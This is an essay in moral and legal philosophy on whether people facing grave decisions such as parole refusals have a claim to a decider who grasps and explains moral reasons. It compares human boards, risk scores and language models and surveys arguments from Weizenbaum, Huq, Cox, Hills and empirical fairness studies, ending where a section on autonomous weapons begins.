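# The claim to be judged by an agent that can grasp and explain moral reasons

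## The claim and its background

Courts, parole boards and public agencies make decisions that can take away a person's liberty, income or medical treatment. As officials use statistical scores and machine-learning systems for more of these decisions, philosophers and lawyers have asked whether people have a claim about who or what decides, in addition to any claim about the outcome. One proposal is that a person has a moral claim to be judged by an agent that can grasp the moral reasons bearing on her case and explain them to her. She could accept that a decision was correct and followed the rules, but still object that it was not made by an agent able to understand her case.

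An invented parole case illustrates the problem. A woman has served six years of a ten-year sentence for robbery and applies for release. Her file records two earlier convictions (the first at fifteen), a fight in her third year in prison, a completed bookkeeping course, and a letter from her sister offering a room. In the first version, a board member reads the file, hears her for half an hour and refuses. He tells her that the fight worries him, that she has no work arranged, and that he puts the safety of the people she might rob above another year of her freedom. In the second, a clerk copies a handful of facts from the file onto a form, which is used to calculate a points-based risk score. The total is above the cut-off, so she gets a letter refusing release and giving her score. In the third, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) processes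 the file and a transcript of her statement, then writes a four-page opinion refusing release. The opinion discusses the fight, the course and her sister's letter in good, even considerate prose.

Suppose the file contains enough to defend the refusal, the three procedures make mistakes equally often, and none of them treats any group of prisoners more harshly than the others do. What, if anything, can she complain about in the second and third versions?

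The prisoner can object that nobody weighed anything to produce her score. The form has no line for her sister's letter, and adding one would help less than it seems, since the form would then only count letters. If she asks why a conviction at fifteen should keep her in prison in her thirties, the clerk can tell her how many points it carries and perhaps how well it predicts reoffending, but that does not answer her question.

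The opinion is harder to object to, because it supplies what the letter lacked. She would have to argue that whatever produced the opinion did not understand the considerations in it, or that those considerations had little to do with the refusal. Both are disputable statements about how the system works, and she would still need to say why they should matter to her. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubts that they should. According to Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), he would accept a computer as a judge if a panel of people found its opinions as good as a human judge's or better. This test covers only the written opinions, whereas the claim concerns what produces them, so anyone who finds the test sufficient has no reason to make the claim.

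### What the claim says

The idea is that when an authority makes a grave decision about a person (the decision-subject), she has a moral claim that the decider be an agent able both to grasp the moral reasons bearing on her case and to explain them to her. A sage who sees what matters but cannot put it into words fails this test, as does a press officer who fluently explains a decision whose point he has never understood. A board member who has both abilities but decides by tossing a coin would literally satisfy the claim. Supporters of the claim are unlikely to accept that, so the natural reading also requires the decider to use the abilities in her case, which makes the standard harder for human deciders to meet as well.

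"Judged" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers verdicts, sentences, parole decisions, and refusals of benefits or medical treatment. In each case, an authority assesses someone's case against a standard, with grave consequences for that person. Some of these decisions, such as guilty verdicts, involve blame, but refusing someone a kidney transplant normally does not. A lottery for scarce hospital beds can have equally grave consequences, but it involves no judgement of anyone.

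On the usual analysis in moral philosophy, if a person has a claim to something, somebody else owes it to her, and whoever withholds it without sufficient reason wrongs her in particular. She may then complain on her own behalf and ask for a remedy. The prisoner may also sensibly wish for a morning hearing, or for a board member who has a sister too, but no one wrongs her by leaving these wishes unmet. A right, in the sense relevant here, is a claim weighty enough that others must honour it even when this has some disadvantages. Claims can still be outweighed. If the human board made twice as many mistakes as the score, her claim on the decider might well be outweighed by her own and everyone else's interest in accurate decisions. She would still have had a claim, and its defeat would leave something to regret or make up for.

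A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against treating someone in a certain way. The chance that the woman will rob somebody again counts against release, and the six years she has already spent in prison count in favour of it. Moral reasons differ from predictors. If people with early convictions reoffend more often, then her conviction at fifteen raises her score. Yet a board member might think a child's offence should count for little against a grown woman, or even see it as a sign of a hard start in life that favours leniency. The same fact can therefore raise her predicted risk and reduce her blame. Someone has to decide how the two together bear on keeping her locked up, and the claim is about who that should be.

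Operative reasons are the considerations that produced a decision, and justifying reasons are those that someone offers to show that it is right. The two can differ in any of the three versions. Suppose the board member decided as he did because the woman would not look at him while she spoke. Then the fight and the lack of a job are justifying reasons, possibly good ones, and her manner is the operative one. With the score, the points produced the decision, while the justification (that the score predicts reoffending, and that the public is entitled to protection) comes from the agency that adopted it. The language model's opinion contains many justifying reasons, but whether any of them was operative is a factual question that reading the opinion cannot settle. An explanation whose justifying reasons are also the operative ones is an aligned explanation. Whether the claim requires an aligned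 explanation is a separate question.

### One ground among three

Philosophers have discussed the claim mainly as support for a broader right to a human decision, that is, a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. Linda Eggert, then a philosopher at Oxford, distinguished three possible grounds for that right in a lecture (abstract in Magdalen College 2024). The first is human dignity. The second is people's "desire to be judged" by someone or something that can understand and explain moral reasons. The third is that the right partly constitutes certain democratic values and helps people to exercise them.

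The grounds differ in what would satisfy them. On many understandings of dignity, a machine's decision could violate it however well the machine reasoned. On the democratic ground, citizens suffer a loss together, in addition to anything that happens to the prisoner. The claim does not mention human beings, so an artificial agent that could grasp and explain moral reasons would satisfy it, while a human official who lacked these abilities would not. It supports a right to a human decision only if humans have these abilities and machines lack them. That premise is at least partly empirical, and whether it is true could change from one decade to the next. Eggert uses the word "desire", but a desire, even one that almost everybody shares, does not put anyone else under a duty. A defender of this ground must therefore also show that others owe people what is desired here.

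John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, combines several of these considerations. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a research fellowship programme, he describes a right to have a human make the initial decision, rather than a right to appeal from a machine to a person. He regards Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a qualified legal form of this right. His main argument is that processes matter as well as outcomes. People support trial by jury, he says, even if a panel of experts would decide better. He then asks whether an AI system could adequately explain what justifies its decisions and be answerable for them, and whether those decisions could show the reciprocity and solidarity possible when one human judges another.

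The claim covers justifying explanation but not reciprocity between fellow humans, since no amount of moral understanding would make a machine a fellow human. The jury is an awkward example for the claim in any case, because juries in common-law trials usually return a verdict without giving reasons. People who value jury trial must therefore value it mostly for something other than explanation.

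Eggert attached three cautions to her scheme. She suggests that justifying the right is possible but "surprisingly involved", and that the right may give people considerably more than they expected. The abstract does not explain this second caution, but the claim suggests one way it could happen. If grasping and explaining moral reasons are what count, the right counts equally against an overworked official who signs refusals without thinking about them. Her last caution is that broader principles of justice, which do not reduce to individual rights, may in many cases better achieve what people want from the right. For example, if a parole system keeps poor prisoners in longer because they have no address to go to, giving each of them a more thoughtful decider would do little to solve that problem.

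An abstract gives only headings and conclusions, so the arguments have to come from other sources. Eggert is now at Stanford. Her profile for the same fellowship programme, AI2050's *Linda Eggert*, describes a project on the ethics of delegating to AI that includes the right to a human decision, but it lists no publication on that right.

### Weizenbaum, D'Amato and Moor

The dispute is much older than machine learning. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a conversation program called ELIZA. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry 2023) describes how its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's typed words back into questions. Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he took up a question that some of his colleagues thought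 had an obvious answer: what does a judge, or a psychiatrist, know that we cannot tell a computer? He called even asking this "a monstrous obscenity". Commentators commonly credit the question to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, though his name does not appear in the passage of the book that Moor (1979) reproduces in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*

Weizenbaum argued that a computer's socialization, the knowledge it picks up from its experience of the world, must differ from a human being's, so its intelligence would always be alien to a certain range of human affairs. McCarthy, in a hostile review, took him to mean that computers were too stupid, but Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. His book says that computers could make judicial decisions,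 perhaps even correct ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In the longer extract given in Berry (2024), *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum adds that the limits on using computers are a matter of what ought to be done, and that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, nobody should now give them tasks that demand wisdom.

Part of this anticipates the claim, since Weizenbaum grants that the outcome is correct and objects to what produced it. In a 1972 article, which Berry also quotes, he had worried about explanation too. He argued that if no human is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", there is no theory to agree or disagree with, and so no basis for a challenge. Elsewhere his concern is closer to dignity. In his reply to McCarthy, he repeats that an individual is dehumanized whenever he is treated as less than a whole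 person, and his main fear about computer psychotherapy was that patients would come to see themselves as objects.

McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, rejected the argument from alien experience by pointing to people who cannot see, hear or speak but still develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. The example shows that understanding can survive a great difference in sensory experience. But it shows less about computers, because these people still have human bodies and fears and were raised by other humans.

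The following year, *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (D'Amato, 1977) applied the question to courts. D'Amato, a law professor at Northwestern University, assumed for the sake of argument that the law had become fully determinable, so that existing law settled even the hardest case. His imagined computer would take in the facts of a dispute and return a number. A positive number meant that the plaintiff won, a negative one that the defendant did, and a number near zero that the case was close. The computer would use multiple regression, a statistical technique, to measure how closely the facts of a new case fit those of thousands of earlier cases that plaintiffs or defendants had won. Lawyers would have to remove irrelevant facts by hand. Otherwise, D'Amato warned, if parties whose names had a certain number of letters tended to win, the program might use that too. Such a program has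 many operative considerations but no way to distinguish which of them are reasons. The second refusal in the parole case derives from this kind of program.

D'Amato proposed that computers start with questions of procedure, jurisdiction and choice of law rather than parole, because he thought the public would prefer a cheap and prompt answer to these questions over a right one. He considered criminal cases the worst place to begin, partly because juries have sometimes acquitted defendants in defiance of the law, and a computer bound to follow the law could not provide that safeguard. Such juries often act on moral reasons that the law does not recognize.

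D'Amato answered the worry about losing human judgement by pointing to its faults. He asked whether "human judgement" was just a euphemism for arbitrariness or bias, and imagined a judge with a subconscious liking for deferential litigants. He observed that judges are very good at rationalizing their results in suitable legal language, so the reasons they give may not be the ones that led to their decisions. He did count "a sense of dehumanization" among the drawbacks of his scheme, and he allowed that a machine without empathy might reach bizarre results. He treated the first as a feeling and the second as a risk of bad decisions, and did not raise the possibility that whoever decides a case owes the litigant reasons.

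The philosopher James Moor then noticed that Weizenbaum's word "bases" was ambiguous. It could mean the computer's internal operation or the justifications it could give, a distinction close to the one between operative and justifying reasons. Moor argued that Weizenbaum had not shown, in either sense, that people must always refuse. We usually trust human decision-makers because of how they perform, without seeing their internal workings. It is also at least conceivable that a computer would give outstanding justifications, ranging from detailed precedents to "a superb philosophical theory of justice".

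Moor himself thought that competence should be tested. Where the standards are clear, a record of results is enough, so if a bettor keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters that he cannot say how. Where the standards are fuzzy, as with a professor's grades, one has to look at the justifications. Parole decisions involve both kinds of standard. It is clear enough whether a released prisoner robs again, although nobody finds out whether those kept in prison would have. But no record of results could settle whether a one-in-four risk of robbery justifies another year in prison.

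Even for the fuzzy cases, Moor treats justifications as evidence that the decider is competent, so they are no longer needed once there is better evidence. According to the claim, the decider owes the prisoner an explanation even if nobody doubts its competence and the score has never been wrong. Anyone who believes this has to say what the prisoner would still lack if she received the best possible decision without an explanation.

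## How the claim differs from claims to accuracy, fairness and a better decision

Most complaints about automated decisions concern mistakes or bias. A prisoner can make the same complaints about a human parole board, and a sufficiently accurate and fair machine would give her no grounds for them. Finding out whether she has any further complaint requires comparing a human board with an equally accurate and fair machine.

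A claim to accuracy may be a claim to the correct decision in one's own case, or only to a procedure that seldom goes wrong. American law leans towards the second. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), points out that the Supreme Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a true verdict, even in capital cases, and accepts a system that keeps the overall risk of error low enough. A claim to fairness is comparative, requiring the authority to treat like cases alike and give equal chances to people whose cases are equally strong. A claim to a better decision is a claim to whichever available decider, human or machine, does best on accuracy, fairness and whatever else matters.

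Some imaginary parole deciders help separate these claims from the one discussed here. An oracle always gives the correct answer about release, but no reasons. A lottery gives every applicant the same chance, whatever her file contains. A biased judge considers a woman's case carefully, refuses her parole for good reasons and explains them to her, but he releases men from his home town whose cases are just as weak. Finally, a judge and a machine reach the same decisions, all of them correct and fair, and write identical opinions, but only the judge understands what the opinions mean.

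| Decider | Accurate in her case? | Fair? | Best available results? | Satisfies the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lottery | Only by luck | Equal chances, but for unequal cases | No | No |
| Partial judge | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Judge who matches the machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine that matches the judge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The oracle is the hardest case for supporters of the claim. Suppose the prisoner knows that the oracle is always right. She has no grounds for an appeal, but she cannot tell whether the fight or the conviction at fifteen kept her in prison. If she wants to know only so that she can do better next year, a list of things to change would be enough, and another oracle could supply it. But the claim requires an explanation of why those facts justify keeping her locked up. Anyone who thinks she has nothing left to complain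 about once she has the correct answer and the list should reject the claim here. Supporters cannot reply that the oracle might be wrong, because the example stipulates that it never is. One might doubt that anything could always be right about parole without understanding it, but an oracle that understood everything and kept silent would still fail to explain its decision.

Whether the lottery is fair depends on who enters it. If two prisoners have equally strong cases for one bed in a release hostel, drawing lots is fair and, as with the hospital beds, the claim does not apply. A board that drew lots among all its applicants would give them equal chances, but it would be declining to judge their cases even though those cases differ.

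The partial judge shows that a decider can satisfy the claim and still treat someone unfairly. His favouritism played no part in his thinking about this woman, but she still has a serious complaint, because he held her to a standard from which he excused others. If he had instead refused her because she came from the wrong town, the reasons he gave her would have hidden his real one, and he would not really have used his understanding in her case.

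Nobody could tell the matching judge and machine apart by comparing their decisions or opinions, however many they read. Whether the claim favours the judge depends entirely on how each arrives at the words, which makes the claim hard to enforce. People do care about some hidden differences of this kind. A letter of condolence means less once the recipient learns that her friend's assistant wrote it. But condolences are supposed to express what the sender feels, and one would have to argue that a parole decision should resemble them in any way.

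### Being judged as an individual

The prisoner might also object that her score depends on what other people with similar files have done. She would then be claiming a right to be judged as an individual, on her own conduct and merits.

Huq takes this objection seriously but doubts that it counts against machines in particular, because a program can use facts specific to one person and a human official can rely on statistics. Generalisations are also not wrong in themselves. Governments require seat belts and school vaccinations based on evidence about whole populations, and Huq sees no obvious objection to using the same kind of evidence for predictions about bail or parole.

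He thinks the objection is stronger when an authority is assigning responsibility for a past event. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because of those odds, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. The friend would have noticed if the screen had been another colour, but the owner would not. In the prison, a guard who saw the woman fighting is like the friend, and someone who knows only that nine-tenths of the women on her wing joined in is like the owner. If the prison punished women on those odds alone, staying out of the fight would not protect anyone from punishment, so the punishment would not deter fighting.

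Huq then asks why this should be the individual's complaint, since the interest in deterrence is the state's. The individual can reply, fairly convincingly, that punishing her for a fight she stayed out of wrongs her whether or not it deters anyone else. But her reply concerns evidence, and a human board could rely on the same bad evidence.

A decision can treat someone as an individual without meeting the claim, and vice versa. A program could process every recorded fact about her, including video of the fight, without grasping why any of it matters. A board member could tell her that one in four people with her record robs again, and that he thinks this is too great a risk to impose on shopkeepers. He relies on a statistic about other people, but he understands why it counts against releasing her and explains this to her.

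### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

According to the better decision argument, objections to machine deciders show only that people should get better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gives a detailed version for decisions that the state makes in large numbers and has plenty of past data on, such as those on welfare, hiring and bail. It leaves out many of the matters that courts settle at trial.

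Huq begins by asking what a human decision is. People choose a system's data and the outcome it predicts, and they keep adjusting it afterwards, so no system now in use decides without human involvement. A right to a human decision therefore has content only if it means human judgement at a particular moment, after the system has classified someone. Supporters of the right then have to explain why the timing matters. Huq looks for an answer in accuracy, the interests of the person judged, the way the state ought to act, and wider effects on society.

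On accuracy, he argues that machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. He cites a study of domestic violence arraignments, which estimated that using a machine instead of judges could halve the share of repeat offenders among those released, from 20 to 10 per cent. He also mentions critics who doubt that anyone can predict violence by individuals. He considers it a serious problem of equality if errors fall more heavily on one race, but one that human deciders also produce, possibly with more errors overall.

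The person judged may want to take part in the decision. Huq replies that criminal defendants mostly take part through lawyers, and that an untrained defendant may find a trial as baffling as an algorithm. He also denies that a human decider always protects the dignity of the person judged. When she appears before a board, a powerful stranger discusses her failings and may come to dislike her, and a machine might spare her both. She may hope for mercy, but nobody owes it to her. He thinks the wish to talk to a human being may be little more than "an aesthetic preference".

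A human decision-maker may also know something that the system does not. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for federal housing assistance failed because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the case troubling but insists on counting all the other cases too. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some districts, and some studies found wider racial disparities. When probation officers overrode risk scores, the predictions got worse. A right of appeal would not single out people like Taylor either, since wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case. If a system lacks relevant facts, Huq would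 rather improve its data for everyone.

This evidence bears on whether human review reduces mistakes. Someone who makes the claim could accept all of it, because she is not saying that a decider who understands her will be right more often. But she must admit that satisfying the claim may harm other people by making decisions less accurate, and the sentencing figures suggest that this harm can be large.

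Huq comes closest to the claim when he considers whether the state must act on reasons and give them. He observes that officials often don't, as when the Supreme Court turns away appeals without explanation. He also argues that machine decisions do have reasons behind them, which the designers supplied when they chose what the system should predict and from what data. But these are reasons for having a scoring system and for building it a certain way. Nobody who supplied them had heard of this prisoner or read her sister's letter. Huq could answer that legislators also bind people by general rules without considering each of them, but legislators set up parole boards because they wanted somebody to consider each prisoner.

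The wider effects include officials trusting machines too readily and power shifting towards whoever holds the data. Huq shares some of these worries, but he expects more from audits and institutional reform than from a right that scattered individuals must exercise. He tentatively concludes that people might instead have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system making it would not rely on flawed training data and would meet common industry performance standards. He leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would require.

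Huq also makes a large exception for decisions with "an ethical or other normative element", which he says machines are not suited to make, either now or in the foreseeable future. Someone subjected to an algorithm on such a matter might have a legitimate complaint about "the inaptness of the method employed", more than about its accuracy. The prisoner's complaint about her score is very similar. Huq treats parole as a prediction, but a forecast doesn't settle the moral question of how great a risk justifies another year in prison. On his own terms, then, his argument seems to support using the machine to forecast risk but not to refuse parole.

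### Who knows what "better" means?

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, used a more general name in a 2024 essay, *A Right to a Better Decision*. In Courtney Cox's reconstruction in *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026), Coglianese and Huq share a strategy. They take a value that others cite in favour of human deciders, such as dignity or freedom from bias, and restate it as a standard for decisions. They then ask which decider meets the standard better, and the answer depends on what engineers can build. If a system is biased, for example, people have a right to a repaired system or a less biased human, whichever is better.

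Cox, who teaches law at Fordham University, thinks the same strategy now threatens Huq's exception for moral questions. Huq wrote before language models could produce passable discussions of ethics and plausible judicial opinions. If a machine can produce these, defenders of the better decision argument will compare its opinions with a judge's, as they compared its forecasts with a judge's. A supporter of the claim therefore cannot rely on the exception and needs a reply to the argument itself.

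One reply is that how a decision is made, and by whom, can be part of what makes it better. If "better" refers only to results, such as fewer mistakes and smaller disparities, the argument assumes that nothing else about the decision matters to the person judged, which is the point in dispute. If "better" covers everything of value, it may also cover the decider's understanding of that person's case. A right to the better decision could then sometimes be a right to a decider who understands, and the argument would no longer count against the claim.

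This does not show that understanding makes a decision better. It also allows defenders of the better decision argument to count understanding as one value and weigh it against others. If the board wrongly detained ten prisoners in every hundred and using the score reduced that to nine, they might say that sparing one prisoner outweighs the board's understanding. Huq writes that the concern should be with a system's overall mix of wrongful decisions, not with one person's case. A claim, however, belongs to one person. A better mix also benefits her by lowering her own risk of a mistaken refusal, but whether that makes up for being judged without understanding depends on how weighty the claim is, which the arguments for it have to establish.

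Cox replies that the better decision argument assumes we know what a better decision would be. Often we do not, because of what she calls normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do. It can remain even when all the facts are known. The designers of a self-driving car might know exactly whom it would injure by turning and whom by going straight on, and still not know whether it should turn. Cox distinguishes this from disagreement, since somebody deciding alone can be uncertain too. It also differs from the technical problem of getting a machine to do what its makers want, because the makers do not know what they should want it to do.

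Cox says the usual solution is to "just pick", meaning that the makers choose the theory they find most plausible and build it into the machine. She objects that this violates dominance and ignores the stakes. Her examples are lawsuits before an automated judge, but the same objections apply to parole.

Suppose the makers of a parole system are 90 per cent confident in a safety theory and 10 per cent confident in a desert theory. Under the safety theory, parole exists to protect the public, and a board should refuse it when the risk is too high. Under the desert theory, a prisoner who has served enough time and tried to reform must go free. The invented numbers below show how serious each mistake is under each theory, with 0 for a decision that the theory allows.

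| Decision | Safety theory (90%) | Desert theory (10%) | Expected seriousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release Anna | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse Anna | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Release Beth | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Refuse Beth | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Anna's risk is exactly at the limit, so the safety theory allows either decision, while the desert theory requires release. In decision theory terms, release dominates refusal, because it is at least as good whichever theory is true and better if the desert theory is. A machine that contains only the safety theory has no basis for choosing release over refusal, so it may well refuse her.

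Beth's risk is slightly over the limit. On the safety theory, releasing her would be a small mistake, but on the desert theory, refusing her would be a grave injustice. The machine follows the safety theory, so it refuses her. Refusal has an expected seriousness of 10 (a tenth of 100), compared with 0.9 (nine-tenths of 1) for release. On these odds, refusing her makes sense only if the injustice would be less than nine times as serious as the small mistake.

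The calculation for Beth assumes that both theories measure mistakes on the same scale. Cox admits that rival theories may not share a scale and that nobody has a general solution to normative uncertainty. Her charge about dominance does not require a common scale, because it relies only on release never being the worse option for Anna.

Cox uses these points to revive the demand for individual treatment. A fact that the chosen theory ignores may be the one that should decide a particular prisoner's case, and a wise judge would notice it. She suggests replacing the question whether humans or machines decide better with a question about "scope of choice", meaning how much to settle at once. One can plan a week's meals in advance or order each dish as one goes. A machine with a fixed objective settles a great many cases together. This suits driving, where it helps to have decided beforehand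 not to swerve for squirrels, even if the rule works badly for the occasional kangaroo. In court, there is reason to decide less at a time, because a new case may raise considerations that nobody had thought of, and it is often easier to be sure about one case than about a whole class.

These are objections to fixing one theory in advance, which people do as well. An agency that orders its human board to refuse everyone without a job makes the same mistake without using a machine. Cox also describes newer designs in which the machine treats its objective as uncertain and asks people questions. And Huq's sentencing figures suggest that real judges with more discretion may differ more from one another without being wiser.

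Cox's critique weakens an argument against the claim but does not offer one for it. A machine that balanced rival theories well but explained nothing would meet her objections and still not satisfy the claim. She also does not think that demands for explanation favour human judges, since she argues that judicial opinions often leave out how judges really decided.

### What people say they want

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments to test how fair a large sample of Americans found human and machine judges. In the first, each participant read about a fictional man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, giving 24 versions of the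 story. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. A hearing raised the ratings of both deciders, even though in the algorithm's hearing Smith just spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Interpretable decisions also helped narrow the gap. An algorithm that offered a hearing or an interpretable decision could seem as fair as a human judge who did not.

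"Interpretable" had a narrow meaning here. Participants read that the decider had used a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. The clerk's points form in the parole case would also count as interpretable in this sense. The experiment therefore shows that people value being able to follow how a result came about, but it did not test whether they want someone to justify it to them.

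Beliefs about the decider's accuracy and thoroughness accounted for more of the gap than beliefs about whether the decider understood Smith's position or whether Smith had a chance to speak. This makes it harder to cite public opinion in support of the claim. The analysis was exploratory, though, and understanding a litigant's point of view is not quite the same as grasping the moral reasons in his case. Participants also may not have fully believed what they read about the algorithm's competence.

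Later studies add a mixed arrangement, in which a human judge considers an algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested it in two experiments with 7,651 participants, using sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The arrangement removed the fairness gap even when the judge barely examined the recommendation, though the gap closed completely among White and conservative participants and only partly among Black liberals. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) likewise found that people rated AI judges as less fair, both in their procedures and in how they treated the parties, and viewed mixed decisions much like human ones. Henning and Langenbach (2026) report that giving reasons also makes public decisions seem fairer.

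Most participants are content with a barely attentive judge who glances at a recommendation and signs it. Such a judge has not grasped the reasons in the case and so does not satisfy the claim, which shows how far people's preferences can differ from it. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

People may also want a human judge without being owed one, just as nobody owes the prisoner her morning hearing. Preferences change with experience, and Huq suggests that what seems dehumanising today may seem ordinary to the next generation. Indifference does not cancel a claim either, since a prisoner who does not care to see the evidence against her may still be entitled to see it.

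Governments have reason to take these findings seriously, because people are more willing to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair. But that is a reason of public policy, and it would apply equally if the public were wrong about what makes a procedure fair. A supporter of the claim might instead treat the preference for human judges as evidence of a widely shared moral intuition. She would then have to show that the intuition concerns moral understanding, but the only analysis here of why people prefer human judges points mainly to accuracy and thoroughness, which a better machine could supply.

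## What it takes to grasp a moral reason

Whether a machine could satisfy the claim depends on what grasping a moral reason involves. Many recent writers start from the distinction the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills drew between moral understanding and moral knowledge in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009).

Suppose a new member joins the parole board. The chair, whose judgement he has every reason to trust, tells him that the woman's conviction at fifteen should count for little. He now knows that it should. If the chair adds that this is because she was a child, he also knows why. But he may still not understand why. Perhaps he has no idea what her age has to do with it, and would have been just as ready to believe that the conviction counts for little because it happened on a Tuesday. Knowledge passes easily from one person to another by testimony, that is, by taking someone's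 word for it. Understanding does not, because on Hills's account it involves being able to do several things with the reason. She lists six abilities, and the new member would need all of them, at least to some degree:

1. He can follow someone else's explanation. When the chair mentions the woman's age, he sees that it makes her less to blame, and does not take the chair to be doubting that she committed the offence.
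2. He can explain the point in his own words, without reciting the board's handbook.
3. He can draw the conclusion from the reason. Had he come across her age in the file before anyone mentioned it, he would have discounted the conviction himself.
4. He can draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason. The next applicant robbed a shop at thirty because a violent partner forced her to. She was no child, but she too had little control over what she did, and he sees that her conviction should also count for less.
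5. He can supply the reason when he hears only the conclusion. If a colleague says that the board is discounting the conviction, he works out that her age explains it.
6. He can supply a similar reason for a similar conclusion. If the board also discounts an offence that a man committed during a psychotic episode, he can say why.

The abilities that concern similar cases best distinguish understanding from a good memory. Someone could memorize many explanations, but none would fit an applicant unlike any they had read about.

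A parole decision also involves several reasons at once. A board member might understand why the woman's age, the fight and her sister's letter each matter, and still be unable to say how to weigh them against each other. The claim must therefore also cover why, on balance, these reasons justify another year in prison. People can understand this more or less well, so a supporter of the claim has to say how much understanding is enough.

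Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017) that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list cannot explain why first-personal experience matters in achieving it. For example, a board member who had been locked up himself might understand something about another year in prison that his colleagues' explanations had not taught him.

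Hills's account of what understanding is helps the prisoner more than her reasons for valuing it, which have a lot to do with the character of the person who understands. Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, a summary of a talk, describes Hills's virtuous person as "her own moral compass", whereas someone who relies on testimony only has access to one. But nobody owes the prisoner a board member of excellent character. It is also unclear that relying on testimony is wrong. A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), grants that testimony gives at best knowledge and that relying on it is often less than ideal, but denies that this makes relying on it bad. Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013) surveys competing explanations of why trusting others on moral matters seems odd, including that there is no moral knowledge to pass on. If the new member may properly defer to a wise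 chair, the prisoner needs a further argument that the member owes her an understanding of his own.

### Four judges

Suppose four judges read the same file and refuse the woman parole. Only one of them grasps the reasons and explains them to her, as the claim requires.

The silent judge sees what matters. He gives the old conviction little weight, takes the fight seriously without exaggerating it, and notices how much depends on whether the prisoner has work. When she asks why he refused, he can say only that it felt too soon. Hills counts giving explanations among the abilities that make up understanding, so by her standard he understands only partly. On Sliwa's view he might understand fully. The claim excludes him either way, and he leaves the prisoner in about the same position as the oracle did. A colleague might be able to draw out his reasons and write them down. The two might then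 satisfy the claim together, provided the colleague recorded his actual reasons and did not invent better ones.

The glib judge has read thousands of decisions and knows which phrases go with which kinds of case. He finds the past decision most like the prisoner's case, copies its result and writes a fine opinion. The prisoner receives good reasons, but nobody kept her in prison because of them. If she asked him something that no earlier decision had covered, he would answer with whichever stock phrase seemed closest.

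The stamping judge neither grasps nor explains moral reasons, so he fails both of the claim's requirements. The requirements are separate, and an argument for one may not support the other. Someone who cares only about what the prisoner gets to read will object to a judge who grasps the reasons but doesn't explain them, but not to one who gives a fluent explanation without grasping the reasons.

It is hard to say how the glib judge differs from a judge who understands. Suppose his phrases fit every question a person could think to ask him, including new ones. As far as anyone could tell, he would then have all six of Hills's abilities, and a person who still denied that he understood would have to say what he lacked. Most arguments that machines cannot grasp moral reasons are attempts to identify what the machine lacks.

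### Having the ability and using it

Another judge has made careful, well-explained parole decisions for twenty years. One Friday, with forty files left, he refuses the woman parole without opening her file. He understands why a childhood offence should count for little, but not why this woman should stay in prison, because he does not know that she was fifteen, that she got into a fight or that her sister has a spare room.

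Even if he had read and understood the file, he might have refused her because someone had robbed his daughter that week. He could have explained a refusal very well, but his understanding would have played no part in his decision. A rule that a human being must decide does nothing to prevent either failure. It ensures at most that the decider has the general ability to grasp and explain moral reasons, and some human beings lack even that.

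A judge's ability to grasp moral reasons is worth something to the prisoner even when he doesn't use it, because she can demand that he read her file and decide again, and she can blame him for not having read it. It would make no sense to demand this of the clerk's form. But she also has a claim to have that ability used in her case, so she had a complaint on Friday however capable the judge was.

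### Rules and right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered two arguments against machine deciders in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They were writing about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, and wanted objections that better engineering could not remove.

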